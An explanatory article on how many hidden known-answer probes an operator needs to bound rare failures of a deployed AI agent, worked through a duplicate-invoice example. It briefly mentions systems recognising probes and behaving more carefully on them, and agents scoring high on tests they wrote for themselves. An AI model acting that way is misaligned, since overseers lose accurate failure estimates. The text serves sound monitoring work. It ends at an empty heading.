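# How many seeded probe tasks are needed to bound rare AI failures

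## What a seeded probe measures

A seeded probe is a task with a known right answer that the operator of an AI system places, unannounced, among the system's real tasks. The operator then compares the system's result with the known answer. Operators can use probes to estimate how often a deployed system fails, especially when failures are rare and would otherwise go unnoticed. Rarity also makes the method difficult. A system that fails once in ten thousand tasks will pass 100 probes without a failure 99 times out of 100, so an operator learns almost nothing about failures this rare from a clean record of that length. The questions that follow are how many probes an operator needs and whether the results apply to real tasks.

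### A planted duplicate invoice

A company can use an AI agent, a language model that can act through tools, to process supplier invoices. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes one such system, which looks for duplicate invoices by approximate matching, checks invoices against purchase orders and contracts, and executes payments. Sometimes a supplier bills twice for the same delivery, and the agent may pay both times. To find out how often the agent would miss a double charge, the finance department can plant duplicate invoices.

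1. Build the task and its answer. Someone takes an invoice that the company paid last month, changes its number and date, leaves the delivery and the amount alone, and writes down the right outcome: the agent must hold the payment and flag the invoice for a person.
2. Insert it at random. A random draw decides when the forged invoice enters the queue, so that probes do not bunch up in quiet hours or follow a pattern.
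3. Let the system act. The agent gets no notice. (The company does need a way to stop the money if the agent pays.)
4. Grade the result against the outcome written down beforehand.
5. Count the probes run and the failures among them.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents offline rather than in live traffic, but its definition of a probe works as a checklist for both. A probe needs an environment in which the agent can act, an instruction, a checker that returns pass or fail, and a reference solution. The reference solution must pass the checker, and an agent that does nothing must fail it. An agent that does nothing never pays the forged invoice, so it would pass a checker that only tests whether money left the account twice. The checker therefore has to test whether the agent flagged the invoice.

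Over 1,451 rounds of building, 349 of Huang and colleagues' candidates failed these execution checks, and an AI reviewer rejected 638 more that had passed them. The reviewer's most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 323 rounds, the checker did not test the outcome that the instruction asked for. Language models generated these tests from fairly elaborate benchmark tasks, and a duplicate invoice is easier to get right, so the rejection rate of about two in three rounds need not apply to every probe. Still, an operator who skips the review risks counting defects in the test as failures of the agent, or the reverse.

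The operator must also decide what counts as a failure. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on building agents for business tasks, one of which is to review supplier invoices and flag those that a human should stop. Alongside overall accuracy, it separately scores the share of bad invoices that the agent flagged, because a missed flag is the expensive mistake in accounts payable. A planted duplicate invoice measures only missed flags. An agent that flagged every invoice would pass every probe of this kind but be useless, and detecting this requires probes that use valid invoices.

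### Why the answer has to be known

Most real work has no answer key. When the agent pays a real duplicate, the ledger shows an ordinary payment, and the failure goes uncounted until a supplier or an auditor notices it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) name missing ground truth (verified correct answers) as a notable barrier to monitoring, because for live work it is often late, expensive or never available. Users' reactions can reveal some failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to look for misbehaviour in how users respond, but a double payment that nobody noticed produces no response. More monitoring does not solve the problem either. OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much its own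 monitoring misses on open-ended real traffic, according to the trade outlet SecurityBrief. Counting misses requires independent knowledge of what there was to find, which the operator has with a probe because they put the problem there.

Compare the usual alternatives:

- A pre-release test runs before launch on tasks that somebody selected, and most such tests, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cover too little, represent real use poorly and are recognisable as tests.
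- Grading a sample of real outputs keeps the tasks realistic, but the grader must spot each failure without a key, and Williams and colleagues, who used AI models as graders, concede that even validated grading may be imperfect.
- Waiting for incident reports turns up only what someone noticed and bothered to report, and participants in the workshops behind the NIST report complained of weak incentives to report and of incident monitoring that depends on news coverage.

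### Control words and gold items

Organisations used hidden known-answer tasks on people long before anyone tried them on AI agents. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that showed website visitors two distorted words from scanned books in random order. One was a control word whose reading the system already had, and the other was a word that text-recognition software had failed to read. Visitors who typed the control word correctly passed as human, and the system recorded their other answer as a plausible reading of the unknown word. If the first three people agreed on a reading that neither of two recognition programs had produced, the unknown word became a new control word.

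*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) describes "seeding" control items among online workers' tasks without telling the workers which items are controls, and calculates how many each worker should get. It cites the firm CrowdFlower's "gold data" as an example already in wide use. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

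Data labelling, the paid work of annotating examples for AI systems to learn from, relies on the method today. Workers at the labelling company Appen receive pages of 5 to 10 rows, one of which is a test question they cannot identify, according to Appen's *Quality Management* page. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a setting that also withholds the answer afterwards, so workers never learn they took a test.

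Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a small case from the medical-AI company Qure.ai. Three hired annotators transcribe recordings of calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, translate them into English and extract facts such as symptoms and places. Each batch holds 30 recordings. Twenty-seven are new, and the annotator's answer becomes the record once a reviewer accepts it. The other three are gold items that doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have already annotated, and the annotator cannot tell which they are.

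Khan had first considered giving every recording to all three annotators and trusting the answers on which they agreed. But if all three mishear a muffled word in the same way, they will agree on a wrong answer, and with so few annotators the shared mistake will go unnoticed. The same objection applies, probably with more force, to an operator who has several copies of one AI model check each other's work.

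Unlike the forged invoice, Qure.ai's gold items are real calls, and Appen makes test questions only from items already in the project's data. When a failure depends on an unusual condition, such as a supplier billing twice under different numbers, real work contains few known examples, so the operator has to make them and then check how closely they resemble real work.

### The running example and its symbols

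Suppose a deployment handles 1,000,000 real tasks a month and its operator adds 10,000 probes to them. The operator wants to know how often the system fails on real tasks, but the probes directly measure only how often it fails on probes, and the two rates may differ.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of probes | n | probes run and graded in the period | 10,000 a month |
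| Probe share | r | probes run per real task | 0.01 |
| Probe failure rate | p | chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen probe | unknown; estimated from the probes |
| Real failure rate | q | chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen real task | unknown; the rate the operator wants |

By this measure, reCAPTCHA had a probe share of 1, since each unknown word came with a control word, and Qure.ai's is 3/27, or about 0.11. Both are far above 0.01. But a Qure.ai annotator can claim at most two batches a day, which contain six gold items in total. At that rate, seeing 10,000 gold items would take more than four and a half years. Six a day is enough for Qure.ai to check whether an annotator scores above a threshold of 85 or 90%, but far too few to find an error that the annotator makes once in 10,000 recordings.

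A failure is a probe on which the graded outcome differs from the correct one. A clean record is a set of graded probes with no failures. Confidence is a property of the rule used to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from a record. Over many uses, a rule with 95% confidence gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that this month's bound has a 95% chance of being right. Power is the chance that a probe programme raises the alarm when the failure rate has a stated bad value, such as one in a thousand.

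Let Xᵢ be 1 if the system fails on probe i and 0 otherwise, and let K = X₁ + … + Xₙ be the number of failures. A clean record means K = 0. An upper bound U, computed from the record, has 95% confidence if P(U < p) ≤ 0.05 for every p. If the operator raises the alarm at c or more failures, the power against a bad rate p₁ is P(K ≥ c) when p = p₁.

### The model behind the counts

To attach probabilities to K, the simplest model treats each probe as an independent trial with the same chance p of failure, like repeated tosses of one very lopsided coin. K then follows the binomial distribution:

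P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k probes out of n. The average number of failures is np, and the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten thousand, the running example yields one failed probe a month on average, but 37% of months have no failures, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. An operator who estimated the failure rate from a single month's count would report zero in more than a third of months, even though the system had not changed.

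The model has three weak points: dependence between probes, errors in grading, and differences between probes and real tasks.

Independence requires that, for a given p, the result on one probe carries no information about the result on the next. A thousand duplicates made from one template are far from independent. An agent that compares only invoice numbers will miss nearly all of them, and one that compares deliveries and amounts will catch nearly all, so the thousand probes provide little more information than one. Huang and colleagues have some evidence on how often failures behave this way. They took proposed explanations of agents' failures, built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the surroundings, and reran the same agent. They tested 94 explanations on at least three new tasks each. The failure recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks for 20 explanations,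 in some but less than two thirds for 26, and in none for 48. Some failures therefore recur when their trigger does, so probes that share the trigger will tend to fail together.

Errors in the answer key can be counted as system failures. When von Ahn and colleagues measured reCAPTCHA's accuracy on 24,080 words of old newspaper text, they used professional transcriptions as the answer key and found 189 errors in the key, against 216 in reCAPTCHA's own output. At that error rate, the key would produce about 78 spurious failures among the 10,000 monthly probes even if the system never made a mistake. Labelling practice differs on how to handle wrong answers in the key. Appen lets project owners correct them and updates the scores of workers who had missed the question. Khan freezes a copy of the key as soon as a gold item enters a batch, so later edits don't change scores already issued. Appen's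 rule looks safer for counting rare failures, since a few wrong answers in the key can outnumber the true failures, but a frozen copy is still useful as a record of what the grader used.

Probes may also be unlike the real tasks, in which case p and q differ. Inserting a forged invoice at a random time does not make it resemble the duplicates that suppliers actually send, and the forged invoice may well be easier. In the experiments of Srivastava and colleagues, the models that built agents also wrote their own tests for them, and 86 of 132 builds reached a near-perfect score on those tests. In a closer look at builds by one model, Claude Opus 4.8, scores on the self-written tests rose by 16.9 points on average during improvement, while scores on tests the model had not seen rose by 3.2. A system may also tell a probe from real work and take more care over it, which is the problem of recognition.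 Using p as a stand-in for q assumes that what the operator measured on probes also holds on real tasks. This is the transport assumption, and the binomial formula cannot check it. Running 100,000 probes instead of 10,000 would estimate p more precisely but would not narrow the gap between p and q.

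## What a record without failures proves

Suppose the invoice agent gets all 10,000 of a month's probes right. The operator can reasonably rule out values of the probe failure rate p above a threshold given by the binomial model, but cannot conclude that p is zero. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 probes would still get through 37% of such months without a failure.

### The rule of three

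The chance of seeing no failures in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate, and it falls quickly as p grows. With 10,000 probes, the chance is 5% if the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, and less than 1 in 20,000 if the rate is 1 in 1,000.

The upper bound U at 95% confidence is the rate at which the chance of a clean record has dropped to exactly 5%:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

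If the true failure rate is above U, the chance of a clean record is less than 5%. An operator who quotes U after every clean record will therefore quote too low a figure at most 5% of the time.

The shortcut comes from taking logarithms, which gives n ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small U, ln(1 − U) is very nearly −U, so U ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n. In the running example, the exact bound is 2.995 in 10,000 and the shortcut gives 3 in 10,000. The shortcut is fairly close even for a sample as small as n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%.

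Other confidence levels change only the constant, which is 2.30 for 90% confidence and 4.61 for 99%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one, so its upper end after a record without failures is ln 40 / n, or 3.69/n. Statistical software often prints the two-sided interval by default, so two teams with identical records can report ceilings that differ by almost a quarter if only one of them uses that interval.

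Turned around, the exact formula gives the number of probes that must all pass before an operator can claim a given ceiling:

| Ceiling on p | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more probes, while lowering the ceiling on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. At 10,000 probes a month and 95% confidence, the operator can reach a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 in nine days but needs three months for 1 in 10,000.

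### Origins in medicine, and present use

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, an article for doctors. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents that work through many steps, traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of the 1983 examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The ceiling on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The report is good news, but it can't show that the new agent is as safe as the old one, which would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

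In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to declare an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

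The same arithmetic applies when AI developers test whether a model refuses harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to eight public sets of test prompts. A model that produces harmful output on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of a clean record on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59% chance on AdvBench, which has 520. Even a clean record on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, supports a ceiling of only 0.14% on the failure rate.

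In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use this relation to work out how rare a behaviour they can expect to see. They took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts, and had OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. A language model then graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. With 100,000 samples, a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of turning up at least once. By the same rule of three, if a behaviour never turns up, the upper bound on its rate is 3/100,000, or 0.003%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies to each behaviour separately, but for all 19 bounds to hold together at 95% confidence, a standard correction raises the constant from 3 to about 5.9. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential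 sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) takes this correction as its starting point.

The formula requires n, the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published, and points out that a reported 0% with no denominator and no rounding convention does not establish that there were zero failures. Four failures in 1,000 also round to 0%. One of the results came from many attempts at a single task, and an operator can't simply enter those attempts into the formula as independent trials.

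### When a few probes fail

Sooner or later a probe fails, and the rule of three no longer applies. Clopper and Pearson's method covers this case too. After k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%:

P(K ≤ k) = 0.05 when p = U

With k = 0 this is the equation from before. For larger k a computer solves it, but for rare failures there is a shortcut. The number of failures then follows very nearly a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average count m = nU. After one failure the equation becomes

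e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05

and its solution is m = 4.74, so the bound is 4.74/n. After two failures it is 6.30/n.

| Failures | Observed rate in 10,000 probes | Upper bound, 95% | Clean and failed probes needed for a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 in 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.74 in 10,000 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 2 in 10,000 | 6.30 in 10,000 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 5 in 10,000 | 10.5 in 10,000 | about 10,510 |
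| 10 | 10 in 10,000 | 17.0 in 10,000 | about 16,960 |

A single failure therefore raises the ceiling by only 58%, which the operator can offset by running 58% more probes. As failures accumulate, the ceiling also falls relative to the observed rate, from nearly five times that rate after one failure to 1.7 times after ten.

The operator must not discard a run that contains a failure and start again. A system that fails on 1 probe in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 probes in a row. Over 20 such runs, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 64%, so a "95%" ceiling based only on the clean run is worthless.

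An operator can legitimately start a new record after changing the system, and must do so. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the old record can't simply carry over because a repair may introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the one it replaced. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. An operator who patches the agent's prompt after every failed probe may go for months without a long record of any one version.

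### Why the usual error bars vanish

Most people who put error bars on a percentage use the normal approximation. Its interval is the observed failure rate p̂ plus or minus a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which estimates the spread from the data. After n tasks without a failure, p̂ is zero, so the estimated spread is also zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

The bootstrap, a popular method that needs no formula, breaks down in the same way. It draws thousands of new samples, with replacement, from the original sample and measures how much the result varies between them. If the original sample is 10,000 passes, every new sample is also 10,000 passes, and the failure rate is zero no matter how many samples the bootstrap draws.

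An interval from 0 to 0 misses the true rate in every month without failures. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a supposed 95% interval is therefore wrong at least 37% of the time. In *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997) warned clinical researchers that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse events occur.

The normal approximation and the simplest bootstrap still give upper bounds that are too low after the first failure. With one failure in 10,000 tasks, their one-sided 95% bounds are 2.6 and 3 in 10,000, while the exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound is 4.74 in 10,000. An operator with very few failures should therefore use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which any statistics package can compute.

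### A ceiling is not an estimate

The ceiling of 3 in 10,000 is the largest failure rate that the operator can't comfortably exclude, not an estimate of the actual rate. If the rate were 3 in 10,000, only one month in 20 would pass without a failure. A clean record is also compatible with a rate of zero.

The ceiling can also rise without the agent getting worse, because halving the number of probes doubles it. Eypasch and colleagues made this point about small surgical series, where a high ceiling reflects the small number of patients rather than the surgeon's skill.

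Using the ceiling as an estimate can even lead a cautious person to take more risk. Smith, one of the three statisticians behind the 2002 paper, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for certain metabolic disorders in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms. Using the "conservative" ceiling of 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate put that chance under 2%. It was 5.3% with the best single figure that Winkler and colleagues could justify, 1 in 14,000. The ceiling made the illness look less likely, which could lead a parent to take the result too lightly. Operators of AI systems can make the same mistake. If they compare an agent with human clerks and treat the ceiling on its failure rate as its actual rate, the agent may lose only because it has had fewer probes.

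The other common mistake is to read the 95% as the chance that the system is safe, when it describes the rule. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate versions of an agent fail on 1 probe in 1,000, and the other 100 never fail. If each version runs 2,995 probes, all 100 perfect versions will have clean records, but so will about 45 of the bad ones. Of the 145 versions with clean records, 31% are bad, even though the rule for the ceiling worked as designed. That share would be smaller if fewer of the candidates were bad, but the operator can't learn the starting mix from a clean record alone.

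### The Bayesian reading

To calculate the probability that the failure rate p lies below some value, the operator needs a Bayesian prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p is before any probes. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which works like an earlier record of a failures and b successes. After n probes without a failure, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n).

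With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing. After n tasks without a failure, the updated distribution has 95% of its weight below about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the bound from the rule of three. An operator who accepts this prior and sees no failures in 10,000 tasks can say there is a 95% probability that p is below 3 in 10,000.

But other priors are just as defensible as neutral choices. The standard Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives a ceiling of 1.92/n, more than a third lower for the same clean record. Priors that put even more weight there can bring the ceiling arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of prior would matter little if the data contained many failures, but a clean record contains too little information to override it.

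Winkler and colleagues, who are Bayesians, concede that results which depend this much on the choice of "neutral" prior aren't objective. Both standard priors put half their weight on failure rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent in clinical use. They suggest basing the prior on existing knowledge instead. For the new contrast agent, they choose a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% ceiling is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the figure from the rule of three.

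Most of this apparently strong reassurance was there before the first of the 167 patients was observed. The beta distribution fitted to those two figures already gave a probability of roughly two in three that the risk was below one in a million. Few radiologists who supplied the two figures would have agreed with that. Someone who doubts that the new agent resembles the old one would also object that this is what the patient data were supposed to settle.

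Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because people who have to make a decision need the probability of what will happen next, which a ceiling doesn't supply. That is a good argument, but the classical method's 5% error limit holds for every value of p, so a vendor and a customer with quite different suspicions can agree on the bound. The Jeffreys ceiling doesn't guarantee that limit. At a true rate of 2 in 10,000, 13.5% of months with 10,000 probes have no failures, and each time the operator would report a ceiling of 1.92 in 10,000, which is too low.

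The 3/n bound therefore seems better for convincing an outsider. A Bayesian calculation is more useful for an internal decision about costs, if the operator states the prior and also tries a second prior.

### How many real failures a clean record allows

A failure rate ceiling of 3 in 10,000 can still allow many failures over a large volume of real work. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures for language models as the number of queries times the failure rate, a first approximation that treats queries as independent.

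Let N be the number of real tasks in a month. With a probe share of r, the operator runs n = rN probes. After a clean record, p may be as high as 3/(rN). If the real failure rate q equals p, which is the transport assumption, the expected number of real failures may be as high as

N × 3/(rN) = 3/r

N cancels, so the ceiling on the number of real failures depends only on r. In the running example r is 0.01, so a month of 10,000 clean probes is compatible with an average of 300 real failures a month. For a company with ten times the traffic and ten times the probes, the ceiling on the failure rate is ten times lower, but the ceiling on the number of failures is still 300. To lower it to 30, the company would have to raise r to 0.1, or one probe for every ten real tasks. If the mistakes are minor, 300 a month out of a million tasks may be acceptable. If each one is a double payment of €50,000,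 they add up to €15 million a month.

A longer record without failures lowers the ceiling on the monthly number of real failures, as long as the system stays the same. Twelve months without a failed probe give 120,000 probes against 12 million real tasks. The ceiling is again 300 real failures, but for the whole year, or 25 a month. If the operator switched to a new model in June, the two parts of the year are records of different systems, and the operator needs an argument that the switch made no difference in order to pool them.

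A Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion. With a uniform prior, the chance of no failures in the next m tasks after n clean probes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean probes, the chance of no failures in the next million real tasks is about 1%. With the Jeffreys prior it is about 10%. Under either prior, an operator whose probes were all clean this month should expect real failures next month, unless they have other reasons to believe that the system is nearly perfect.

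### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini used a version of this formula, with hours of operation instead of tasks, to show how little even the best possible test result can tell us. If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer who had no prior opinion should give it a 50:50 chance of running at least another 1,000 hours before its first failure. For the same odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

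The figure of a billion comes from civil aviation, which required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They found that classical and Bayesian methods lead to the same conclusion, usually to within a factor of ten. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million hours essentially has to believe that claim before testing starts.

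They considered whether the developers' track record, redundant versions from separate teams, and mathematical proofs about the design could fill the gap. Each helps somewhat, but they judged that even combined, such evidence fell short of what the most critical systems needed.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. But they found that if a system receives only one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Testing is infeasible in the aircraft case because the software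 handles about ten inputs a second in flight and the tests can't run much faster.

An invoice agent is closer to the exception. Its failure rate is per task, and the operator can run many tasks in parallel. This advantage is smaller with seeded probes, because the operator has to mix them in with real work. At 10,000 probes a month, bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million probes without a failure, or 25 years, and bounding it at one in a billion takes 25,000 years.

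Readers later took the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit on what testing can show, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set one and say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. They add that cheaper computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt was now about the test equipment and the oracle, the part that decides whether an answer is right.

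## How many probes it takes to detect a failure rate or a rise in it

An operator may run probes to see a rare failure at least once, to certify that the failure rate is below a limit, or to detect a rise in the rate. Each purpose has its own formula for the number of probes needed. For rates around 1 in 1,000, about 1,600 probes give an 80% chance of seeing a failure, while an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled can take 37,000.

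### Seeing a failure at least once

The power here is the chance of seeing at least one failure in n probes, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate | 50% power | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 161 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 16,094 | 29,956 |

The 95% column repeats the numbers behind the rule of three because the equation is the same.

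One failure gives an engineer an example to study, but it isn't enough to estimate the rate precisely. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's terrain warning that sounds too late at some combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. Once testers have found the combination, the certification authority still needs to know how often aircraft meet it. One failure in 10,000 probes is compatible, at two-sided 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, which means nearly a million probes if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

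### Certifying a limit without rejecting good systems

To certify at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an operator can run 2,995 probes and accept the system if it fails none of them. This rule rarely accepts a bad system, but often at the expense of rejecting good ones. A system that fails on 1 probe in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would be rejected 26% of the time.

In acceptance testing, the chance of accepting a bad product is the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one is the producer's risk. An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true defect rate. According to *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, industry widely uses these curves to plan batch sampling. SARS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a reliability manual, warns that only an infinitely long test would bring both risks to zero.

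An operator can lower the producer's risk by allowing some failures and running more probes. Tal, McCollin and Bendell, in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, tabulate plans with up to ten allowed failures. Four of their plans for a limit of 1 in 1,000 have these chances of accepting a system:

| True failure rate | No failures in 2,995 | At most 1 in 4,742 | At most 2 in 6,294 | At most 5 in 10,511 |
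|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 55% | 75% | 87% | 98% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Allowing one failure requires 58% more probes and raises the chance of accepting a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 74% to 92%. For a system with a rate of 1 in 100,000, the extra probes raise that chance very little. If a system's failure rate is half the limit, the operator needs about 19,400 probes and has to allow 12 failures to have an 80% chance of accepting it.

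The operator therefore has to guess how good the system is before choosing a plan. A wrong guess wastes probes or leads the operator to reject a good system, but it doesn't weaken the certificate, since every plan accepts a system whose failure rate is at the limit only 5% of the time.

### Comparing two periods

Suppose the invoice agent used to fail on 1 probe in 1,000, and the operator wants to know whether it now fails on 2 in 1,000. If the operator has only a sample of probes from each period, both rates are uncertain. For a comparison with n probes in each period, the standard formula is

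n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided false-alarm chance of 5%, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. This gives about 18,500 probes in each period. The operator should expect 18.5 failures in the first period and 37 in the second. Chance typically moves those counts by about 4 and 6.

| Rise from 1 in 1,000 to | Probes needed in each period |
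|---|---|
| 1.5 in 1,000 | about 61,700 |
| 2 in 1,000 | about 18,500 |
| 3 in 1,000 | about 6,200 |
| 5 in 1,000 | about 2,300 |

At 10,000 probes a month, an operator needs eight weeks to run 18,500 probes. Comparing one month with the next gives only a 57% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 failures in 1,000. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 185,000 probes in each period, or a year and a half of probing at the same rate.

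In tests of AI models before release, it also takes far more prompts to compare two failure rates than to certify that one is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that certifying a harmful-output rate below 1% takes 299 prompts without a harmful output, while distinguishing a model with a 1% rate from one with a 0.5% rate takes 3,679 prompts per model. Seven of the eight public prompt sets in the paper are large enough to certify a rate below 1%, but none gives more than a 59% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 0.5%.

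The comparison takes fewer probes if a long record has already established the old rate. Suppose the operator knows that the rate was 1 in 1,000 and raises the alarm when a month's 10,000 probes include 16 or more failures. Each month, the chance of a false alarm is then 4.9%, and the chance of detecting a doubled rate is 84%.

Both periods also need the same mix of probes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes an image classifier that gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. If a probe mix shifted that far between two periods, the measured failure rate would rise from 6% to 14% even though the system hadn't changed.

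### Repeated looks

The calculations so far assume that the operator fixes the number of probes in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, a deployment runs for months and people check the dashboard every day, which makes them more likely to see the result they are looking for by chance.

A team that restarts its count after every failure will in the end get a clean run from a bad system. The average number of probes until the first clean run of length n is

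[(1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1] / p

A system that fails on exactly 1 probe in 1,000 takes about 19,000 probes on average to produce a run of 2,995 without a failure, which is less than two months in the running example. Even a system that fails twice as often produces such a run after about 200,000 probes on average.

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. The monthly alarm at 16 failures has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm each month, and a 45% chance of at least one over a year. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, calculate that if an operator issues 100 independent certificates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance that at least one is wrong.

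Tal and colleagues made a subtler version of this mistake. They recommend accepting a system as soon as it satisfies any of their plans, so a system with one failure in its first 2,995 probes can still be accepted at 4,742 probes or, failing that, at 6,294. Each plan has a consumer's risk of 5%, and they conclude that the combined procedure also meets the 5% requirement. But in their own simulation, the procedure accepted a system exactly at the limit in 11 of 100 runs, and the exact probability of doing so is 9.4%.

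### A fixed plan

The simplest remedy is to commit in advance.

1. Before the first probe, write down the limit, the number of probes, the number of allowed failures and the date of the decision.
2. Run all the probes, and don't stop early because the results look good.
3. Apply the rule once, on that date.

Checking the results once requires no extra probes. An operator who wants to check several times can schedule the checks and divide the 5% error allowance among them. With twelve scheduled attempts to certify a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, each attempt gets 0.42%, and certification requires about 5,480 probes without a failure, instead of 2,995 for a single attempt.

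For the monthly alarm, dividing the 5% false-alarm limit by twelve raises the threshold from 16 failures to 20. False alarms then occur in 4% of years, but the alarm detects a doubling of the failure rate in 53% of months rather than 84%.

### Anytime-valid bounds

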